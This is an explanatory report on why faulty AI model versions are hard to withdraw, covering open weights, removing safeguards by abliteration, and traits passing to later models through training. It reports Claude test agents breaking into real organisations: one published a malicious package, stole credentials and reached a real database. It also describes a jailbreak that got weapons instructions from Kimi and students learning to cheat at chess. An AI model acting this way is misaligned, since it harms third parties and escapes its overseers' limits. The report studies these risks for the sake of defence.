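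By then people had been running the model for two months. Alibaba could retrain it and publish a new version, but everyone with the August files would have to hear about it and switch. Users could protect themselves without waiting for Alibaba by blocking the model's internet access or allowing only approved addresses. Zhang recommends treating an open model like any other program downloaded from the internet. Restricting network access works for every mirror, quantised copy and fine-tune, whether or not its owner knows of the fault. It would not help with flattery or bad advice, which reach the user through the model's ordinary answers.

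### What a developer can still do

Developers usually respond to a bad release by publishing a better version, which they can do without anyone's permission, but many users will keep the old one. Kim cites studies of ordinary software which found that Java programmers largely ignore warnings that a function is out of date and never replace most of their uses of it. Users of a hosted model eventually have to act because the old version is shut down. An open-weight model has no shutdown date, so a project can ignore the warning indefinitely.

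*When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026), a study of software built on downloadable models, found that projects tended to add new models alongside old ones instead of replacing them. Old model names can also remain in settings files and tests long after a project has stopped using the model. None of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face dated from 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's summer report. Automatic downloads by old software probably inflate the older models' counts, but each one also puts an old version on another machine.

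Warnings work best for users who return to the developer's page. They normally go in the model card, the document that describes a model's uses and risks. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". A third of all models on the site had no card. A person who downloads a third-generation fine-tune may therefore never see a warning that IBM or Google added to the original. Some developers make people accept conditions before downloading, which can give them a list of users to contact, but the list won't include anyone who downloaded from a mirror.

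*When AI Models Become Dependencies* recommends that hubs publish machine-readable withdrawal dates. A company's tests could then fail when a developer withdraws a model, much as Kim proposed for hosted models. The withdrawal notice would also have to pass from each model to its derivatives, which requires labels identifying the parent model, and these are often missing.

**Changing the licence** mostly affects future versions. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 are irrevocable, so people who already have the model can keep using it on the old terms. Restrictive licences could give a developer more power because they can forbid certain uses, but derivatives often drop the restrictions. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 pairs of models and their direct derivatives. In 15% of pairs the licences differed, and most changes loosened the terms. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who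 passes on a derivative to include the same terms, but when derivatives of Gemma changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. Laufer and colleagues infer that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of being sued.

**Asking hubs to remove copies** can work quickly when the hub agrees. In May 2026 a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open model for removing personal data from text, reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. Its page had instructions to run a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. Hugging Face disabled it, but by then it showed about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). The attackers had probably inflated the number to look trustworthy. Fakes like this also make it risky to delete an official page, because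 people looking for a mirror can't compare it with the original.

Hubs are less consistent about models that are dangerous because of how people use them. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The version's name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found that the same person still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, and that in July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one and left the others. Removing a model's safeguards doesn't prove that somebody designed it for attacks, so the hub has to make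 a difficult judgement about each model.

A developer may also withdraw its own takedown request. When Runway first published Stable Diffusion 1.5, its partner Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove the model, calling it a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property. Hugging Face flagged the page as disputed, but Stability AI later withdrew the request, according to the discussion thread *Legal issue(s)*. The model stayed on the site for nearly two more years.

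A developer can release a patch, a small file of changes that users load on top of the weights, so that they don't have to download the whole model again. The patch may not fit a fine-tune or merge, whose weights already differ from the original. The developer also can't count how many people install it, because the model runs on users' own machines. Companies that serve open models to customers are the best place to start, since each can correct thousands of users at once. OctoAI had listed WizardLM-2 under a general alias, "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so that it could swap in better versions. If Microsoft had sent it a corrected model, OctoAI could have moved every customer in one step.

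Even a developer that learns of a fault may do none of this. In 2026 the security company Mindgard spent a week getting Kimi 2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, past its safeguards. By the end, the model was producing instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot but had received no reply, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

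### Training weights to resist tampering

Because developers can do so little after release, some researchers have tried to build safeguards that users can't remove. Ordinary safety training is easy to undo. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals largely determines whether it refuses a request. Removing that part, a technique called abliteration, makes the model far more willing to answer. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for this, says it turns a model into an answering machine and that people need not use it for harm.

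Abliteration matters more as open models become more capable. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, with its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request. CBS News reports that a search of Hugging Face for "abliterated" returned more than 8,000 models.

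In one approach, the developer simulates an attack during training by repeatedly fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful material, then adjusts the original so that such fine-tuning fails. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a method called TAR in 2024 that does this, and reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the attacker's training setup could defeat it. Such defences are difficult because the developer has to choose which attacks to train against, while the attacker has the finished weights and can try others for as long as they like.

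Another approach removes dangerous material before training, so that the model learns less of it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights by filtering out text related to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and an attacker with more data and computing power could train them for longer.

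Filtering training data works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers about particular viruses without making the model much worse at anything most people want, but a model that understands software well enough to repair it has also learned much of what an attacker needs. Neither approach would have prevented the faults in Gemma or Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which occurred without anyone tampering with the weights.

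### Stolen weights

A developer that never meant to publish a model can end up in the same position after a leak. In early 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights as a torrent. The developer has a stronger legal claim against hosts of stolen weights than against hosts of an open release, so a hub is more likely to help. But if a thief keeps the only stolen copy private, the developer has no page to report. Retiring the hosted version would then take the model away from ordinary users, while the thief could still run it without the classifiers that used to guard it. Protecting the weights beforehand, as Anthropic said it was doing during its November pause, is far more effective than any response afterwards.

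### Versions that no provider can withdraw

People who rely on a model have good reasons to want one that nobody can take away. Customers of Fable 5 lost it within hours in June 2026 because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Cohere's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that depending on a single provider was a "structural risk" because it could revoke access. His company sells the alternative, but the Fable customers' experience showed that the risk was real.

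A downloaded model also gives stronger protection than pinning, because whoever runs it controls the weights, the classifiers, the software that picks each word and the retirement date. In a thread called *Gemma 3 API not working*, users whose software had stopped overnight reported that Google's API no longer recognised Gemma 3. Anyone with the downloaded weights and suitable hardware could keep running the same model. For a small project, renting or buying that hardware may cost more than moving to Gemma 4, which still worked through the API.

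Open weights can also help in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with advanced closed models. According to CBS News, the safeguards on models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models instead. One was Z.ai's GLM 5.2. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that a US restriction on such models would have prevented an American company from defending its own network. The government could reduce this drawback by getting closed providers to give vetted defenders fuller access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but Hugging Face needed a model immediately and had not arranged such access.

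In a letter that July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged risks but argued that open models let more people find flaws and fix them. Amodei disagreed that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and wrote that the opposite seemed at least as likely.

The cases in this section support the companies' view that open weights help outsiders find faults. Cohere could test Qwen on its own machines, and Vijil could test WizardLM-2 after Microsoft had deleted it, which Microsoft could have prevented if the model had only been hosted. The cases also support Amodei on what happens after a fault is found. Arditi's work helped explain why safety training is so shallow, but it also gave other people a way to remove it. Even a good fix reaches only those who install it, and people who want a model without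 safeguards will look for one.

The balance also depends on who bears the harm. If OpenAI had released GPT-4o's weights, the autistic users who relied on it could have kept it for as long as they had a computer that could run it. OpenAI could not have switched their sensitive conversations to a safer model, and anyone whose dependence was harmful would have had to stop using it without a retirement date to make them. Those users would at least have chosen the risk, whereas the victims of malware written with an abliterated GLM-5.3 have no say in which version the attacker runs.

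## Outputs, data and actions that outlast the version

A developer that controls every running copy of a model can take it offline within hours. The model's earlier outputs remain in people's documents and software, and some become training data for the models that replace it.

### What a withdrawn version leaves behind

| What remains | Who holds it | How it can reach a later model |
|---|---|---|
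| Published text | Websites, search engines and archives | The model finds it in a web search or trains on it |
| Merged code | The customer, or anyone if the code is public | Coding tools read existing code before adding to it, and developers train models on public code |
| Advice already followed | The person who followed it | Only if the person mentions it in a later conversation |
| Chat memory | The developer | The next version reads the notes |
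| Customers' fine-tunes | The developer, on the customer's behalf | The customer trains a replacement on the fine-tuned model's answers |
| Ratings and conversations | The developer | The developer trains on them |
| Changes that agents made to outside systems | The systems' owners | Later agents work on the altered systems |

Published text can reach a newer model through web search, without any training. After Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, xAI said it was working to remove the offensive posts, according to The Intercept (2025), but the name had already become a viral joke. Grok 4, a newer model, had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". xAI changed the prompt to address this, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Deleting the original posts could not have prevented the problem, because other people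 had already repeated them.

Merged code stays in a product until somebody replaces it. Anthropic removed the word limits from Claude Code after four days in April 2026, but customers kept the code they had merged during that time. One evaluation had shown a 3% drop. If that meant three more bad changes in every hundred, a team that merged 200 changes would have about six extra bad changes to find. Searching for code written by Opus 4.7 would not find them all, because the word limits had also affected Opus 4.6. A coding tool that later reads the affected files may copy the same mistakes into new files.

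Advice seldom reaches another model, but it is the hardest output to take back. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. After the rollback, they would have had to ask again to get a different answer.

A customer's fine-tuned model is built on one snapshot, so it inherits that snapshot's faults. Pointing an alias back at an earlier version does not change the fine-tuned model. The customer has to train again on a sound snapshot, and the fault can return if the training data came from the faulty version. For example, a shop might have collected 5,000 replies from the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 to train its own customer-service model. Any model later trained on those replies would tend to flatter customers, even if it started from a sound snapshot.

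### Actions that stopping the model did not undo

An agent can also harm people who have never used the model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In each test, the model had to find hidden text by attacking a fictional target. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

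In one test, Mythos 5 found instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package copied the security company's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into that company's systems.

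Switching off Mythos 5 would have stopped it from going further, and removing the package prevented new installations, but neither step could secure the 15 systems that had already run the package. The security company still had to find out what the model had accessed and replace any credentials it could have copied.

In another case, which Anthropic considered more serious, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the remaining case, an internal research model stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

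The earliest intrusions dated from April, but Anthropic found them only on 23 and 24 July. It was reviewing the records of 141,006 test runs because OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything, so they had had no reason to change their passwords.

These models were being tested without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to released versions, and the company says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. But a released agent that makes a mistake while acting for a customer presents the same problem, and the customer may not have kept such complete records. If an agent sends emails, deletes files or pays invoices, rolling back the model won't reverse those actions.

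### Ratings collected from a faulty version

OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, so ratings of a faulty version may help shape the next one. Suppose a developer trains its next model on 30 days of ratings, and a faulty version handled all the traffic on 3 of those days. If people gave ratings at the usual pace, 10% of the ratings come from the faulty version. Rolling the version back does not remove those ratings from the data, and the developer can remove them precisely only if each record shows which version wrote the answer.

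The actual share could be higher. If the rollout and rollback are counted at half traffic, GPT-4o's April 2025 update handled the equivalent of 3.5 days of full traffic, or 11.7% of a 30-day set. People may also rate answers more often when they like them. If they rated the faulty version's answers 50% more often than other answers, its share in the simpler example would rise from 10% to 14.3%.

The record needs more than a model name, because an alias may stay the same before, during and after a bad release. Even a snapshot's identifier would not distinguish an answer that the updated GPT-4o gave on Saturday from one it gave on Monday, because OpenAI changed the system prompt in between. A useful record therefore includes the snapshot, the prompt version and the time. If a fifth of the faulty version's records had no label and the developer kept them, they would still make up 2.2% of the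 remaining data.

A developer without labels could discard all ratings from the affected dates. For the April update, this would mean losing six of the 30 days, which is probably acceptable. It would be a poor way to deal with Anthropic's routing error of August 2025, which at first affected only a small share of requests. The company would have had to discard 24 days of ratings to remove about four and a half hours' worth. OpenAI did not say in its account of the episode whether it discarded the ratings from the affected days in April.

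### A habit that passed to the next model

OpenAI has traced one harmless fault through several generations of its models, which mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often starting with GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after GPT-5.1 came out, but a single goblin in an answer looked like a joke, and the company did not find the increase alarming.

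Most of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from Nerdy, one of the personalities that users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers did. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the training reward signal meant to encourage this personality tended to score answers with creature words higher than other answers to the same problem.

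OpenAI had applied that reward signal only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. The company thinks later training helped spread the habit. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as training examples, so a rewarded habit gets into the examples and becomes more common in the model's next answers.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often afterwards. But OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of these mentions. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had that personality. OpenAI found many examples with goblins in its training data, and unusually many with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

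This is good evidence that withdrawing a feature doesn't remove its effects from the next model. It is weaker evidence about how those effects carried over, because OpenAI did not report training the same model with and without those examples. The fault was also unusually easy to trace because engineers could search for the word "goblin", whereas no single word identifies flattery.

### Machine-written text on the web

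A developer can search its own records for a faulty version's answers, but answers that people publish online mix with other text, and later models from any company may train on them.

Researchers disagree about how much of the web AI has written. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates, after correcting for detection errors, that about one in four pages available to a web crawler in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on about one in ten pages in June 2026. Both figures include pages that predate AI writing tools, so the share among new pages is higher. Pew put it at about 34% for pages published since ChatGPT's release. A study by Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive put it at about 35% for websites published by mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text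 is making the internet more uniform*.

The marketing company Graphite estimated the AI-generated share at about half, but it counted only English-language articles and lists of at least 100 words. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite ran 55,400 of them through three detection tools and found that the share had stopped rising in early 2025. The share of the whole web can still grow, since new pages keep diluting the old ones. The gap between the estimates of one in ten and one in four is harder to explain. Both cover the whole web and are only two months apart, so the choice of sample and detector must matter a great deal.

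These measurements can't show which version wrote a page, so a developer who wanted to exclude a withdrawn version's text would have to exclude most machine-written text. This is hardly worth doing for a version that lasted a few days. Suppose ChatGPT wrote half of all machine-written pages in a year and AI wrote 35% of new pages. A version that served the equivalent of 3.5 days would then have written about one new page in 600. GPT-4o, which served for over a year, would have written far more.

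### Degradation and distillation

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models get worse when each generation trains on the previous one's output, an effect they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture by listing jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

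Rare content can disappear when a model is trained on an earlier model's output. If a model uses a phrase once in 10,000 sentences on average and generates 10,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that the phrase never appears. The successor then can't learn it from that data, and neither can any later model in the chain.

Some later research made the result look less alarming. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the errors level off if developers add the machine-written text to the original human text instead of replacing it. In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues identified eight different meanings of "model collapse" in the research, and argued that the catastrophic kinds depend on unrealistic assumptions about how developers train models. But an analysis of simplified models by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues suggested that even one machine-written example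 in a thousand can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

For somebody deciding whether to withdraw a version, the goblin case matters more than the debate over model collapse. Collapse is a gradual loss of variety and accuracy over many rounds of training, while a bad release can pass on one specific fault in a single round.

Distillation is a more direct way for a fault to spread, because one company deliberately trains its model on the answers of another company's model. In 2023 Stanford researchers made a model called Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which cost them less than $500 to generate. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but researchers still use text it generated. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used instructions from the Alpaca set in several experiments in *Beyond Owls*.

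Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers imitated its style well but gained little of its factual accuracy. If this is generally true, a model trained on another model's answers would pick up a fault of style, such as flattery, more easily than a strength that might offset it.

Even if a developer withdraws a version after five days, a competitor may already have gathered a large set of its answers, and the developer has no way to make the competitor delete them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

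### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning.

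This happens because the teacher and student started from the same base model. The small weight changes that let the student produce the teacher's numbers therefore also move it towards the teacher's other habits. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the effect to a small number of positions in the data where teachers with different traits would have chosen different words or numbers. Excluding those positions from training mostly removed the effect.

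Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not transfer from a teacher model based on GPT-4.1 to a student based on Qwen. This limit on transfer protects a competitor more than it protects the original developer, whose next version may well start from the same base model as the one it withdrew.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether this works for traits more complex than a favourite animal. They trained a teacher to count letters accurately, then a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. Another teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on that teacher's number lists did the same for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names. A third student, trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess, tried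 to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%.

The chess student and the French student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to possible next words, which contain more information than the finished text. A further experiment, in which students had to predict the output of a small random neural network, failed altogether when they had only the finished text. A developer training a successor to its own model runs a greater risk than outsiders, because it has the probabilities and outsiders usually see only the text.

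Developers often have one model, the judge, score another's answers during training. The judge can also pass a trait to the student model this way, even if the student sees none of the judge's text. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, gave the judge a favourite animal and had it score made-up syllables or numbers written by the student. The student's preference moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

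The effects were small. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in at least five of the 17 cases the student's answers hardly changed. The student models were also very small, with one to two billion weights. But a developer that withdraws a flattering model and keeps using it to grade its successor would be taking a risk that no search of the training text could reveal.

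In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning appeared when they trained a model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additions. It disappeared when they retrained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student trained with Qwen's standard prompt named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4% of answers under that prompt, 19.9% under a ChatGPT prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

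Customers' fine-tunes may therefore be more exposed than a developer's main models, since LoRA is popular for small adjustments. But changes in settings can make the effect appear as well as disappear. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) produced it in Llama models that had seemed immune. They did this by changing which weights they trained, or by adding meaningless words to the system prompt.

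*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of separate examples, and that repeating a smaller set works much less well. Hu and colleagues found that the effect weakens as clean data dilutes the affected data. A successor model that takes 10% of its ratings from a faulty version would probably pick up less than these experiments suggest.

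Hu and colleagues' closest result to the April 2025 episode uses real preference data, in which people or models have marked one of two answers as better. They kept the 25,000 of 740,000 pairs that a flattering model would agree with most strongly. All five models they trained on these pairs became more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the model used to choose the pairs. Thumbs-ups collected while a flattering version is live also favor agreeable answers, but this selection is accidental and much weaker, and the experiment did not test it.

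*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training a student can also strengthen traits related to its teacher's, sometimes more than the original trait. A developer that tests a successor only for the exact fault that led to the withdrawal could miss a related one.

### Finding and notifying the people affected

Anthropic's review is the best evidence for keeping detailed records. Once the company's staff knew what to look for, they took two days to find six bad runs among 141,006. Such records let a developer work out who received a faulty version's answers, what an agent did and which training examples to remove.

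Storing private conversations is a risk, so companies often delete them after a set time. If a company keeps them for 30 days and learns of a fault after two months, as people did with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, it will already have deleted the most useful records. It could keep the model version, time and account number of each conversation for longer than the text. The company would then know whom to contact, though not what the model had told each person.

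Developers notify business customers more readily than the public. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 episode mentions no messages to individuals who might have acted on the model's advice. Finding those people would have been difficult. In the earlier invented case, a model with 100 million users a day gave 3,000 people seriously bad advice over three days. Software that caught 90% of those people and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users each day would produce 2,700 correct warnings and about 300,000 mistaken ones.

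A general notice avoids that problem. OpenAI could have shown every user a sentence giving the dates of the faulty version and advising them to check with a professional if they had followed its advice in changing a medicine or making a large financial decision. Most people would have ignored the notice, but it would have taken little effort.

### Removing the fault from later models

OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data after it identified the cause of the goblins. It found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a simple list of animals would have removed good examples too. Content filtering can't stop subliminal learning, because the data contain nothing suspicious to remove.

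Hu and colleagues' software can check such data before training. It searches for the instruction that would make a model most likely to produce the dataset, then expresses it in ordinary language. When tested on number lists generated by teacher models that loved a particular animal, it identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It was less reliable when the researchers had created the teacher's trait by altering its internal activity instead of its prompt. On the flattering preference data, the result also depended on the model used for the search. Instructions recovered with one model clearly revealed the flattery, while an example recovered with Qwen suggested only a playful tone.

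Other defences change the training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training. It greatly reduced the transfer in models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights and did better than paraphrasing the data, but stronger settings also made the student learn less of its intended task. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that several existing methods work only if the developer already knows which trait to block, and proposes a way to find the trait from the data. After a rollback, the developer usually knows which trait to block.

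A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that lets a detector recognise the text later. In a scheme proposed by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, a secret key divides the possible next words into favoured and unfavoured groups, and the model picks favoured words more often. If the groups are equal, 200 words of unmarked text should contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about seven, so a text with 140 is almost certainly marked.

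If a developer watermarked each version's text with a different key, it could recognise a withdrawn version's text on the web and leave it out of training. Tom Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a watermark can also reveal whether somebody has trained another model on the text, even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. But the developer has to add the watermark before the release goes wrong, and rewriting the text weakens it. Code and short answers may offer too few word choices to carry a watermark.

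**Machine unlearning** means removing something a model has learned, without retraining the whole model. In Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues' approach, the developer divides the training data among several separate models, combines their answers, and saves copies as each one trains. To remove a record, it retrains only the model that used it, starting from the last copy saved before that record. If the developer had shuffled a faulty version's ratings among all the models, it would have to retrain every one, whereas sorting the data by date would confine those ratings to one or two.

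Today's chatbots are not built this way, so researchers have tried editing the weights after training, but these edits can be easy to undo. In 2024 Jakub Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the dangerous knowledge it had supposedly unlearned. A company that used unlearning to remove a faulty version's influence would have to check that the fault did not return after the next round of training.

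**Retraining from an earlier checkpoint** is the most reliable repair, provided that the developer also removes the contaminated data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. The earlier the bad data entered, the more training the developer has to repeat. Suppose the main training takes 90 days and the later fine-tuning takes 30. If the data entered on the tenth day of fine-tuning, the developer repeats 20 days. If it entered halfway through the main training, the developer repeats 75.

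OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, telling GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, and published a command that let users remove the instruction and see the goblins return. It did not report restarting the model's training to remove the habit. The instruction was a sensible fix for a harmless habit, but a developer that found a dangerous one in the same circumstances would have to choose between a long delay and a prompt that leaves the habit in the weights.

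Retraining is usually practical for customers, because a fine-tune may take hours instead of months. They need a clean dataset and a sound snapshot that the provider still lets them train. Once OpenAI closes its self-service fine-tuning in January 2027, its customers who find an inherited fault in a fine-tuned model will have to replace the model instead of repairing it.
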